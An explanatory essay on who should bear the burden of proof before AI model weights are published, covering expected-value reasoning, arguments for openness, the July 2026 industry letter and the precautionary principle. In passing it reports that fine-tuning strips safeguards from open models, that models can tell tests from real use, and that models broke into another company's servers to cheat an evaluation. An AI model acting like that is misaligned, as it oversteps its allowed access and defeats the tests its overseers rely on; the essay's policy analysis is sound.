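# Default rules and the burden of proof for releasing AI model weights

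## What a default rule decides and what a burden of proof is

The most open way to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model is to publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download a copy. Supporters say this helps research, competition and privacy. Opponents fear that criminals or hostile states will use the weights for cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. Nobody can yet say with confidence how large that danger is for the most capable models, but someone still has to decide whether to publish their weights. A default rule determines what happens to the weights when the evidence does not settle the question. A burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and whoever bears it loses if no one produces any.

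### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. They start out meaningless, and training adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a report on published weights that a model's architecture and training data matter too. But the weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone with a copy of the weights has most of what that money paid for.

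An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though the developer usually keeps back the training data and training code. Many developers instead keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access through a website or a programming interface (an API). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, noted that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, among them GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, and cited a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

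In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) listed five properties that distinguish models with published weights: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model on one's own hardware, no way for the developer to withdraw access, and little ability to monitor use. Both the benefits and the dangers come from these properties. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. A small team can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) to work in a language the developer neglected, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a model from scratch.

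Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a pathogen, but a person with the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove those refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, reported that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove current safeguards. Users don't each need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download.

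No one can undo the publication of a model's weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. A closed model, by contrast, can be withdrawn. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have switched off other people's copies.

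Governments and hosting sites can still limit the use of released weights to some extent. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so their users often depend on cloud companies that a government can regulate. Removing a model from the main hosting sites deters casual misusers, though not determined ones. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. A developer can also release a closed model's weights later but can never recall weights it has released, and much of the argument over defaults starts from that asymmetry.

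### Default, burden, standard and cost

The question "is it safe to release?" combines four others. What happens if nobody proves anything? Who has to produce the evidence? How strong must the evidence be to meet the burden (what lawyers call the standard of proof)? Who pays for gathering it?

In a criminal trial, the accused goes free if nobody proves anything. The prosecution must produce the evidence and convince the court beyond reasonable doubt, and the public pays for the police and the prosecutors. An accused person who stays silent and calls no witnesses is still acquitted if the prosecution's case is weak.

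Drug approval has the opposite default, so a drug stays off the market if nobody proves anything. The company must show safety through extensive testing before the regulator lets it sell the drug, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law might restrict dangerous AI. The company generally pays for the trials. The regulator requires good evidence that the benefits justify the risks, but not proof that no patient will ever suffer, which no company could supply.

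These settings can vary separately. Civil and criminal courts both reject a claim that nobody proves, and both put the burden of proof on the side that brings the case. But the standard of proof, which divides the risk of error between the two sides, is lower in civil court. A civil claim usually only has to be more likely true than not, because most people think wrongly losing a lawsuit is less terrible than being wrongly imprisoned.

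Arguments about AI weights become confused when people treat a position on one of the four questions as a position on all of them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) firmly defends openness, yet it accepts that the state could, if necessary, require developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and to document their reasons. These positions are consistent because the developer gathers the evidence, but the weights are still released unless that evidence shows an unacceptable risk. Someone who thinks weights should be withheld by default could just as consistently want public money to pay for the safety tests of a university lab that cannot afford them.

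Who pays for testing can decide the outcome. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four evaluation practices that they proposed for such models. One family met all four, and most met none. A developer loses nothing by skipping the tests if the default is release, but cannot release the weights without them if the default is withholding. The default therefore affects how much evidence is produced, because it determines who has a reason to look for it.

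The standard of proof can have just as large an effect. Requiring developers to prove a model harmless amounts to a ban, because no test can show that nobody will ever misuse it. If the state must instead prove that a catastrophe is coming, release is effectively always permitted, because that proof isn't available until the catastrophe happens. Serious proposals on either side set a standard that a party could in principle meet. Advocates of caution usually call theirs affirmative safety, which means positive evidence that the risk is below a set level, rather than a lack of evidence of danger.

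### The developer's decision and the government's decision

A developer decides whether to publish its own model, while a government decides whether to forbid all developers from publishing theirs, with penalties for those who do. The same person can want different defaults for these two decisions.

One can reasonably hold that developers should be cautious about releasing weights and that the state must still prove its case before forbidding release. A developer that withholds a model gives up something of its own and can soon reverse the decision. A state that forbids publication takes the choice away from everyone, including people who know more about a given model than the officials do, and laws are slow to repeal. Anthropic's conduct roughly fits this position: it sells access to its Claude models through an API, and in July 2026 it joined the chipmaker Nvidia in opposing a general ban,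 as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported.

US constitutional law also treats government decisions differently, because courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids speech in advance, is unlawful. Whether weights count as speech is unsettled, and Mark and Scher think they probably do not. If they do, a licensing scheme would need clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build these protections into any licensing regime, whatever the courts eventually hold. Under such a scheme, the developer must first convince the regulator that the model is safe. If the regulator refuses a license, the burden shifts to the regulator to justify the refusal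 to a judge.

Governments have so far mostly let developers decide whether to release model weights, sometimes after explicitly weighing the question and sometimes by not addressing it. A US export rule on AI, since dropped, exempted published weights from licensing. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The Trump administration's voluntary safety review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. In China, Xi Jinping gave a speech in July 2026 calling for openness as well as security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

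### Two errors and a break-even probability

A decision under uncertainty about whether to release model weights can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful release is the publication of weights that turn out to cause serious harm. A wrongful withholding keeps back weights whose release would have done more good than harm. Both errors are defined by results, so a careful developer who ran every known test can still commit a wrongful release, and a reckless developer can avoid one by luck.

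Wrongful releases are easier to see than wrongful withholdings. A wrongful release may leave victims and a trail for investigators, but no one can count the medical tools that nobody built or the security holes that nobody found because a model was withheld. A default that favours release will produce more wrongful releases and fewer wrongful withholdings than one that favours withholding, but neither default eliminates both errors.

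Let B be the benefit of releasing the model, H the harm if the feared event happens, and p the probability that the release causes that event. Suppose that release brings the benefit whether or not the event happens. The expected value of release is then B − pH, and the expected value of withholding is zero. Release therefore has the higher expected value when B exceeds pH. The two options are equal when p = B/H, the break-even probability.

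The probability p covers only harm that would not have happened anyway. If attackers can do the same damage with an existing model or a search engine, the new release does not add to it. The risk that a release does add is usually called marginal risk.

In a hypothetical case, B is 10 and H is 1,000, measured in the same unit, so the break-even probability is 10/1,000, or 1%. Informed people's estimates of p in this case range from 0.1% to 5%.

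| Estimate of p | Expected harm (pH) | Benefit minus expected harm | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | +9 | Release |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | Break-even |
| 5% | 50 | −40 | Withhold |

The default rule decides this case because nobody has shown whether p is above or below 1%. If the rule allows release unless someone shows that p is above 1%, the weights can be released. If it forbids release unless someone shows that p is below 1%, they must be withheld. The facts, estimates and values are the same under both rules.

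The default has this power only when the estimates straddle the break-even point. Keep the same range for p and reduce H to 100. The break-even probability rises to 10%, every estimate falls below it, and both camps should release. Raise H to 100,000 and it drops to 0.01%, every estimate lies above it, and both should withhold. (How large B and H really are is a dispute of its own.)

A single person with settled opinions can do without a default by averaging the estimates and applying the rule to the result. A group would first have to agree on how much weight each estimate gets, and the experts disagree about that. If every value between 0.1% and 5% gets equal weight, the average is 2.55%, and the model should be withheld under the rule. If the estimate of 0.1% gets nine-tenths of the weight and the estimate of 5% gets the rest, the average is 0.59%, and the model should be released.

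The rule has another, more important weakness: it treats the choice as now or never, although a developer who waits can still publish later. Suppose, with the same B and H, that everyone agrees on p = 0.5%. Releasing now is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the model passes. Suppose also that a six-month delay would reduce the benefit by one unit and reveal for certain whether the danger is real. The developer could then publish only if the model proved safe, which is worth 0.995 × 9, or about 9. Waiting is much better, even though immediate release passed the test. If the six months would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 9 − 5 = 4, which is less than releasing now. Much of the dispute over caution therefore depends on whether delay would reveal anything useful about the danger.

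More elaborate models do not remove the need for a default either. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built one in which benefits and harms flow over time and a separate term covers losses that persist because nobody can recall the copies. The value of a release policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where the integral runs from the release date onwards, b and H are the flows of benefit and harm, ρ is the rate at which future effects count for less, and I is the irreversibility cost. Commey compared four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Each came out best somewhere in the range of possible inputs. How often each one won depended strongly on the bounds that Commey set for the thirteen inputs, and those bounds are where people with different defaults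 would disagree in the first place.

### Why the evidence is thin

One might hope that the estimates of p will soon converge. Several things stand in the way.

The harms that people fear most are rare, so a short record without a catastrophe is consistent with very different levels of risk. If each release carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, ten releases in a row would avoid one 99% of the time. With a 5% chance, which is fifty times as high, ten releases would still avoid one about 60% of the time.

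The capabilities are also new. Researchers outside the companies mostly study models that are already public, and NTIA pointed out that this work provides a baseline but cannot measure models that have not come out yet. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release. Testing before release helps, but it has become harder. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess how much open models added to the risk from other technology.

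Once people download a model's weights, its developer can't log their use, spot suspicious patterns or close accounts, as the operator of a hosted model can. Tse and colleagues suggested some indirect signals, such as abuse of similar hosted systems and the modified versions that people post in public, but conceded that these do not make up for the lost visibility. The benefits are nearly as hard to observe, because a hospital that runs a model privately reports to no one. AI Frontiers counted 160,000 public derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025, which is evidence of a lot of activity but little evidence of its value.

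Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Three families of rule

Proposals for dealing with this fall into three broad groups. One is a presumption of openness, under which developers may release weights unless someone shows serious danger. In the version AI Frontiers published, regulators may restrict a powerful open model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

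Under the precautionary position, capable weights stay closed unless someone shows that release is safe. Mark and Scher take this view of the most advanced models. They say the public should get access to such a model, by download or through an API, only when the government can give assurance that it is safe.

Intermediate rules make the decision depend on what happens before full release. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with restricted access and publish weights last, once enough time has passed without substantial harm and confidence in the safeguards is sufficient. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) ties each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and defers releases that don't meet them. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Under their rule, developers release green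 models in full, release yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and hold red ones for re-evaluation.

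## The presumption of openness: release unless serious danger is shown

In an August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks made the clearest case for presuming openness. According to his biography there, Brooks was then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and had earlier led public policy for Stability AI, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion.

Brooks feared that developers were settling on a rule of releasing models openly only if they are behind the frontier, without anyone having properly argued for it. OpenAI had just released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in half a decade, partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. Meta, which had long championed open weights, had cited safety concerns as a reason to hold back its most capable models. Brooks wanted regulators to permit powerful open models unless one poses an unacceptable risk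 that a less burdensome measure cannot reduce. They would decide what is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against the benefits.

### How Brooks argues for it

Brooks accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than the same model kept closed. His argument depends on how a regulator should treat that danger when the evidence is poor.

Brooks adds a third factor to the probability and size of a harm, which is how much confidence those two estimates deserve. He cites the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control over advanced AI, and that it is unclear how much AI helps anyone develop a pandemic pathogen. He argues that nobody would accept limits on speech, groceries, electricity or the web on evidence like that.

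Using the third factor, confidence, as a literal multiplier can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, a 5% probability meant an expected harm of 50 against a benefit of 10, so the weights stayed closed. Multiplying that harm by a confidence of 0.1 reduces it to 5, so the developer may publish. But doubt about the 5% estimate doesn't make the true probability lower, because it could as easily be 10% as 1%. Multiplying by confidence pulls every doubtful estimate towards zero. This amounts to assuming that a model is safe until someone shows otherwise, which is the presumption that needs to be justified. A better defence would be that past warnings about AI mostly overstated the danger, so it makes sense to lower the next estimate.

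Brooks also argues that people can stop harm at several points besides the model. Banks can block a criminal's payments, social media platforms can remove content, and security firms can fix vulnerable software. Sellers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA can control who buys the materials for a weapon. Brooks grants that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower some risks by keeping their weights private and filtering what users type, but he objects to treating those controls as the main defence against catastrophe.

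This leads to his test for any restriction, which lawyers would recognise as a demand for the least restrictive means. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives real help in designing a dangerous virus. The regulator would first ask whether that danger outweighs the model's benefits. If it does, the regulator would ask whether a less restrictive measure than withholding the weights, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, would reduce the danger enough. The weights would stay closed only if no such measure would.

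Brooks does not say whether the cheaper measure must already be in force. If a screening law would be enough but no legislature has passed one, the test, read literally, would still allow the weights to be released without any screening in place. The test also seems to require the regulator to show that no alternative would work, which is nearly as hard as proving a model harmless.

Brooks also argues that rules written with closed developers in mind burden open ones more. An open developer can't comply with an export control or a duty to check customers, as a closed one can. If a state makes developers liable for what other people do with their models, a closed company can manage the cost, but an open one can't predict it. Laws often exempt models that were cheap to train, but those exemptions don't cover models near the frontier, where Brooks wants open models to be. Brookings' *Why open-weight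 models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case, adding that US rules of this kind would cede leadership in open models to other countries. The imbalance is real, but it does not show that the rules are unfair. If publishing the weights removes controls that reduce risk, any rule meant to reduce risk will burden publishers more.

### The industry letter of July 2026

A year later, much of the technology industry adopted the same position. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights on July 27. The model ranked second on one independent index of general ability and third on another, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

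Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again considering restrictions on Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. The White House had considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

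On July 24, 25 companies and organisations led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*), and by August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic declined to sign, disputing that open weights favour defenders and calling for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models.

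The signatories begin with the economic case. A start-up or a university can build on an open model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition between suppliers keeps prices down, and no supplier can lock in a customer who holds the weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, supported the letter by comparing open models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on. He expects an open model to play a similar role in the next generation of software, and thinks American restrictions would guarantee that the model is foreign.

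On safety, the signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they publish, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which US officials had accused Moonshot of using to copy Anthropic's Fable model. They want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying and no broad limits on the technique.

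The letter also favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read literally, this is a higher standard of proof than Brooks's, because a demonstrated harm has already happened, while he would let a regulator act on confident evidence of a risk. The signatories may have meant something looser, since in the same sentence they welcome evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. But they do not say what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature.

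Many of the signatories stand to profit from what they asked for. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out that open models often run in company data centres and regional clouds, whose owners have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's. Lü (2026), in *25 Giants Raise the Open-Source Banner*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, went through the motives of other signatories too:

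- Nvidia had announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which would help make its hardware the industry standard.
- Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, but it also rents out computing power for open models and does not want to depend on one closed supplier.
- Meta's free models make it harder for closed rivals to charge high prices.
- Venture capital firms back many start-ups that could never afford to train a very large model.

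Brooks now heads public policy at Black Forest Labs, according to OpenUK's profile of him, and that company was among the first 25 signatories.

Opponents of open weights have interests too. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. The signatories may still be right about security, but these interests make the vague word "premature" more of a problem, because companies that profit from open weights will have a reason to apply it to every proposed restriction.

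The campaign seems to have worked. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that after the outcry the administration turned from restricting Chinese models to making American ones more competitive. In August the White House completed an unpublished framework for cooperating with developers before they release powerful models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

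### Lambert on specific fears, cost and delay

Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, defends openness on narrower grounds. (Interconnects signed the letter after it was first published.) In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. Some commentators warned that an equally strong open model would arrive before developers had patched the world's software.

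Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that they had turned a set of unknowns into a general case against open models. He wrote that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He took the new worry more seriously because weak spots in real computer systems are more tangible than the biological risks people had feared earlier. But he wanted both the worry and any remedy to stay limited to hacking.

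He also argued that an attacker who had Mythos's weights would still need the software tools that let the model act on computers, and enough hardware to run it. Lambert guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion parameters, against about 1 trillion for the largest open models at the time, and would need on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day. He warned against basing policy on these figures, but they support his point that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it.

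The cost would mostly stop the least capable attackers, such as bored teenagers, rather than organised criminals. Uren notes in the same newsletter that the US Justice Department links the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than $100 million in ransom payments, which at Lambert's price would pay to run the model for more than 27 years. A criminal might also need the model for only a few days, or might rent time from a company that hosts open models for many customers.

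Lambert also argued that the delay between a capability appearing in a closed lab and someone reproducing it in the open is a blessing, because defenders can use that time to study the capability and fix what it threatens. In April he put the delay at 6 to 18 months. After Kimi K3 was announced, he wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the overall gap between closed and open models had shrunk from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5.

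An overall gap can hide large differences between skills, which supports his demand for specific fears. Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the best closed models on general tests, but the British and American government testing institutes found its hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A model can also trail the frontier overall but nearly match it on a dangerous skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its larger GPT-OSS model before its release in August 2025, in which the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Defenders would have had almost no head start in that area, even though OpenAI had approved the release partly because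 the model was behind the frontier.

Lambert and Brooks also disagree about the argument from delay. Brooks wants open models at the frontier and objects to a permanent gap between them and closed models. Lambert thinks the gap makes openness tolerable, and wrote in July that an open model alone at the frontier would pose "serious risks". His presumption of openness therefore covers only models that follow a closed one of similar strength.

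Lambert's case against a government ban does not depend on the delay. He argued in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that if the US banned an open model and China did not, a criminal could still get it easily while law-abiding American companies lost it. He thought only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world was not close to one. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's ban on models already available abroad would improve safety. It is less relevant to a developer deciding whether to be the first to publish a new capability, because there may be no foreign copy to download.

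### The argument from freedom

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published by the Journal of Democracy in November, Gladstein (2026) argues for open models from the position of a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a closed model, the company that runs it can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Closed models also usually require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. She can run an open model on her own computer without relying on the company or having a credit card.

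Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given dozens of prominent activists AI assistants over the past year. He has seen activists use such tools to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet. Estimates of the value of open weights seldom include these uses, partly because the people who benefit have good reason to keep quiet.

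He admits, however, that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. To run one of the largest open models, a dissident would usually have to rent hardware from a company that a government could again pressure. For now, a rule that restricted only the very largest models would take little from activists who rely on a phone or laptop. They would lose more if ordinary computers became able to run those models.

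Others defend openness as a matter of principle. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, accepts that open AI will empower criminals as well as dissidents, and compares it to strong encryption. On this view, people should be able to use lawful technology without an intermediary that the government can commandeer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* grants that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, but treats the lack of a gatekeeper as a drawback. Someone firmly committed to openness on principle will need more than an estimate that its harms outweigh its benefits before giving it up.

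### When the proof comes too late

The most serious problem with any presumption of openness is that the first convincing evidence of danger may be an attack using a published model. Regulators could then restrict later releases, but attackers could keep using the model already published.

A related problem is that "speculative" can describe any harm that has not happened yet. In August 2025, Brooks could write that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. An AI system breaking into another company's servers to cheat on a test would have sounded speculative then. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did that to Hugging Face during an evaluation in which OpenAI had turned off their safeguards. Those models were closed, so the incident is not evidence of how often people misuse open ones, but it showed that a feared capability was real.

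Demands for strong evidence have also been used to delay action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the examples of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, by making the risks of AI easier to identify and study.

Brooks could accept much of that. He wants governments to build the capacity to spot emerging risks and to fund better ways of predicting how people will misuse or modify an open model. Developers would share the results of any compulsory outside evaluation with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and would have to consider foreseeable risks in their documented release decisions. He argues that such early warning would make a panicked overreaction less likely.

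This answers part of the objection, because evaluators can measure a model's capabilities before release, even though they cannot observe what criminals will do with it. But Brooks also stresses how uncertain the link is between capability and real-world risk. If a regulator may not act on capability alone, a developer could respond to an alarming evaluation with a careful memo and publish the model anyway. Brooks needs to specify which results would be enough to stop a release, and he does not do so in the essay.

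A firmer presumption of openness would require a tradeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone upload any open model, whatever the government concludes about it. He is right, but this does not refute Brooks, who says plainly that he does not want to publish everything.

Lambert's delay suggests another reply. If closed models reach a dangerous capability first, some of the evidence of danger will come from them months before anyone can download an equivalent, so proof would not have to wait for an open release. But closed developers monitor their users and block some misuse, so a few months with little misuse of a closed model would understate the misuse to expect from an open one.

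Supporters of openness can also fairly ask their opponents to count the harms of withholding, but those harms must meet the same standard of proof as the harms of release. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of companies. This may well happen, but it is a forecast about an economy that does not exist yet, and he gives it much more credit than he gives forecasts of catastrophe.

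### What would change their minds

Brooks would accept a restriction in two situations. The first is when a technology is designed for unlawful misuse or has no other plausible use. He cites software that facilitates piracy and export controls on intrusion tools. A general-purpose language model would almost never qualify. The second is when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. This would presumably require showing that a model gives attackers substantial help, that the help leads to serious harm outside the laboratory, and that measures such as DNA screening or faster software repairs would not contain it. He sets no numerical threshold for any of these, so two people who accept his rule could still disagree about a particular model.

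Lambert is more specific about where his limit might lie. He acknowledged in April that cyber abuse may prove to be a red line, above which releasing an open model becomes "morally grey", and he asked for further study of three questions:

1. How can anyone measure hacking ability across open and closed models, and are open models really only 6 to 9 months behind in it?
2. What effect have Mythos and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using it to find and fix flaws in important software, had on security, as measured by someone independent of Anthropic?
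3. If open models are keeping up and the defensive benefits are weak, how can governments monitor, and if necessary regulate, that particular ability in open models?

The third question becomes pressing only if the first two have bad answers, so together they come close to a test for changing the default on cyber-capable models. There is already some evidence on the first, including the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind in hacking. In July Lambert still thought that publishing a model as strong as Mythos would do relatively minor harm, though he admitted that there were few public evaluations. He expected that the harm from publishing the strongest models would no longer be minor as they improved, and called for an urgent programme to equip governments and other independent bodies to test them.

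## The precautionary position: withhold unless safety is shown

Under the precautionary position, the weights of a capable model stay closed unless someone shows that publishing them is safe. The idea comes from environmental law, where people have argued for decades about how much proof a regulator needs before acting. Lambert, by contrast, would let developers publish most models while governments learn how to test the strongest ones.

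### Two strengths of precaution

In the mid-1970s Germany founded its environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a forerunner of the precautionary principle. Past mistakes gave the principle much of its appeal. Regulators had disregarded warnings about asbestos, for example, because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage. Many versions of the principle exist today, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people often cite two as the standard examples.

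The weaker version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments agreed there that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The stronger version comes from a 1998 meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures even where scientists had not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

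Suppose tests suggest, but do not prove, that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The Rio version bars a government from using the gaps in the evidence as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require the government to keep the weights closed, and it doesn't put the burden of proof on either side. Brooks could accept most of this, since he asks for confident evidence of danger, not certainty. The precautionary position applies the stronger Wingspread version, which keeps the weights closed until the developer has answered the worrying results.

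### When the worst case should decide

One defence of the strong version relies on maximin, the decision theorists' rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 1,000, the worst result of release is −990 and the worst result of withholding is 0, so a developer who followed maximin would withhold the model. The developer would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a billion, because maximin ignores probability. That is absurd as a general rule, so defenders of maximin limit when it applies.

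The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) limited maximin to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner thought climate change met all three, because some possible effects were catastrophic, nobody knew the odds of an abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world output, which he considered small next to the danger. In 2006 he added a fourth condition, that the feared outcome must be realistic.

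The condition that probabilities are hard to estimate holds fairly well for weight release, at least for biological attacks, where experts have no useful record of past cases to base estimates on. There is more of a record for cybercrime.

Whether the danger is realistic depends on the model. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a far-fetched fantasy does not justify precaution. If a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, even after an expert has modified the model, the risk of a pandemic is no reason to withhold it.

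A pandemic would clearly be unacceptable, unlike a modest rise in online fraud. Maximin also assumes that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable outcome, but a developer that withholds its model guarantees very little if a competitor publishes an equally strong one a month later. The rule therefore suits a developer well ahead of everyone else, or a group of governments that could restrain all the leading developers, better than it suits a company in the middle of the field.

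The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Gardiner could cite an estimate of 2% of world output, but nobody has a comparable figure for the value of open weights. People would keep the open models they already have, so withholding a new model would lose only the benefits it would have added. If those benefits are small, the loss is small, but the model probably adds little danger too. The models that most need caution are likely to be the ones whose benefits people would miss most.

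Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by reading the condition as met when an outcome is so bad that no ordinary gain could make up for it. Someone who feels this way about an engineered pandemic will think the condition holds however useful the model is. Others will disagree, and further testing won't settle the disagreement. For people who do weigh the gains, Gardiner's conditions support withholding a fairly narrow class of models, those that are well ahead of anything public, offer a realistic route to mass death, and could provide most of their benefits through an API.

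*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his version of the precautionary principle matches our intuitions about clear cases, and describes practices from navigation that together match them better. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. This is awkward for strict believers in precaution, because nearly everyone accepts some tiny risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits.

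### Affirmative safety

A regulator could use Gardiner's conditions to decide when to be cautious, but a developer also needs to know how to get permission. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for high-risk AI in general. The regulator would list the main categories of risk and set an acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below those limits.

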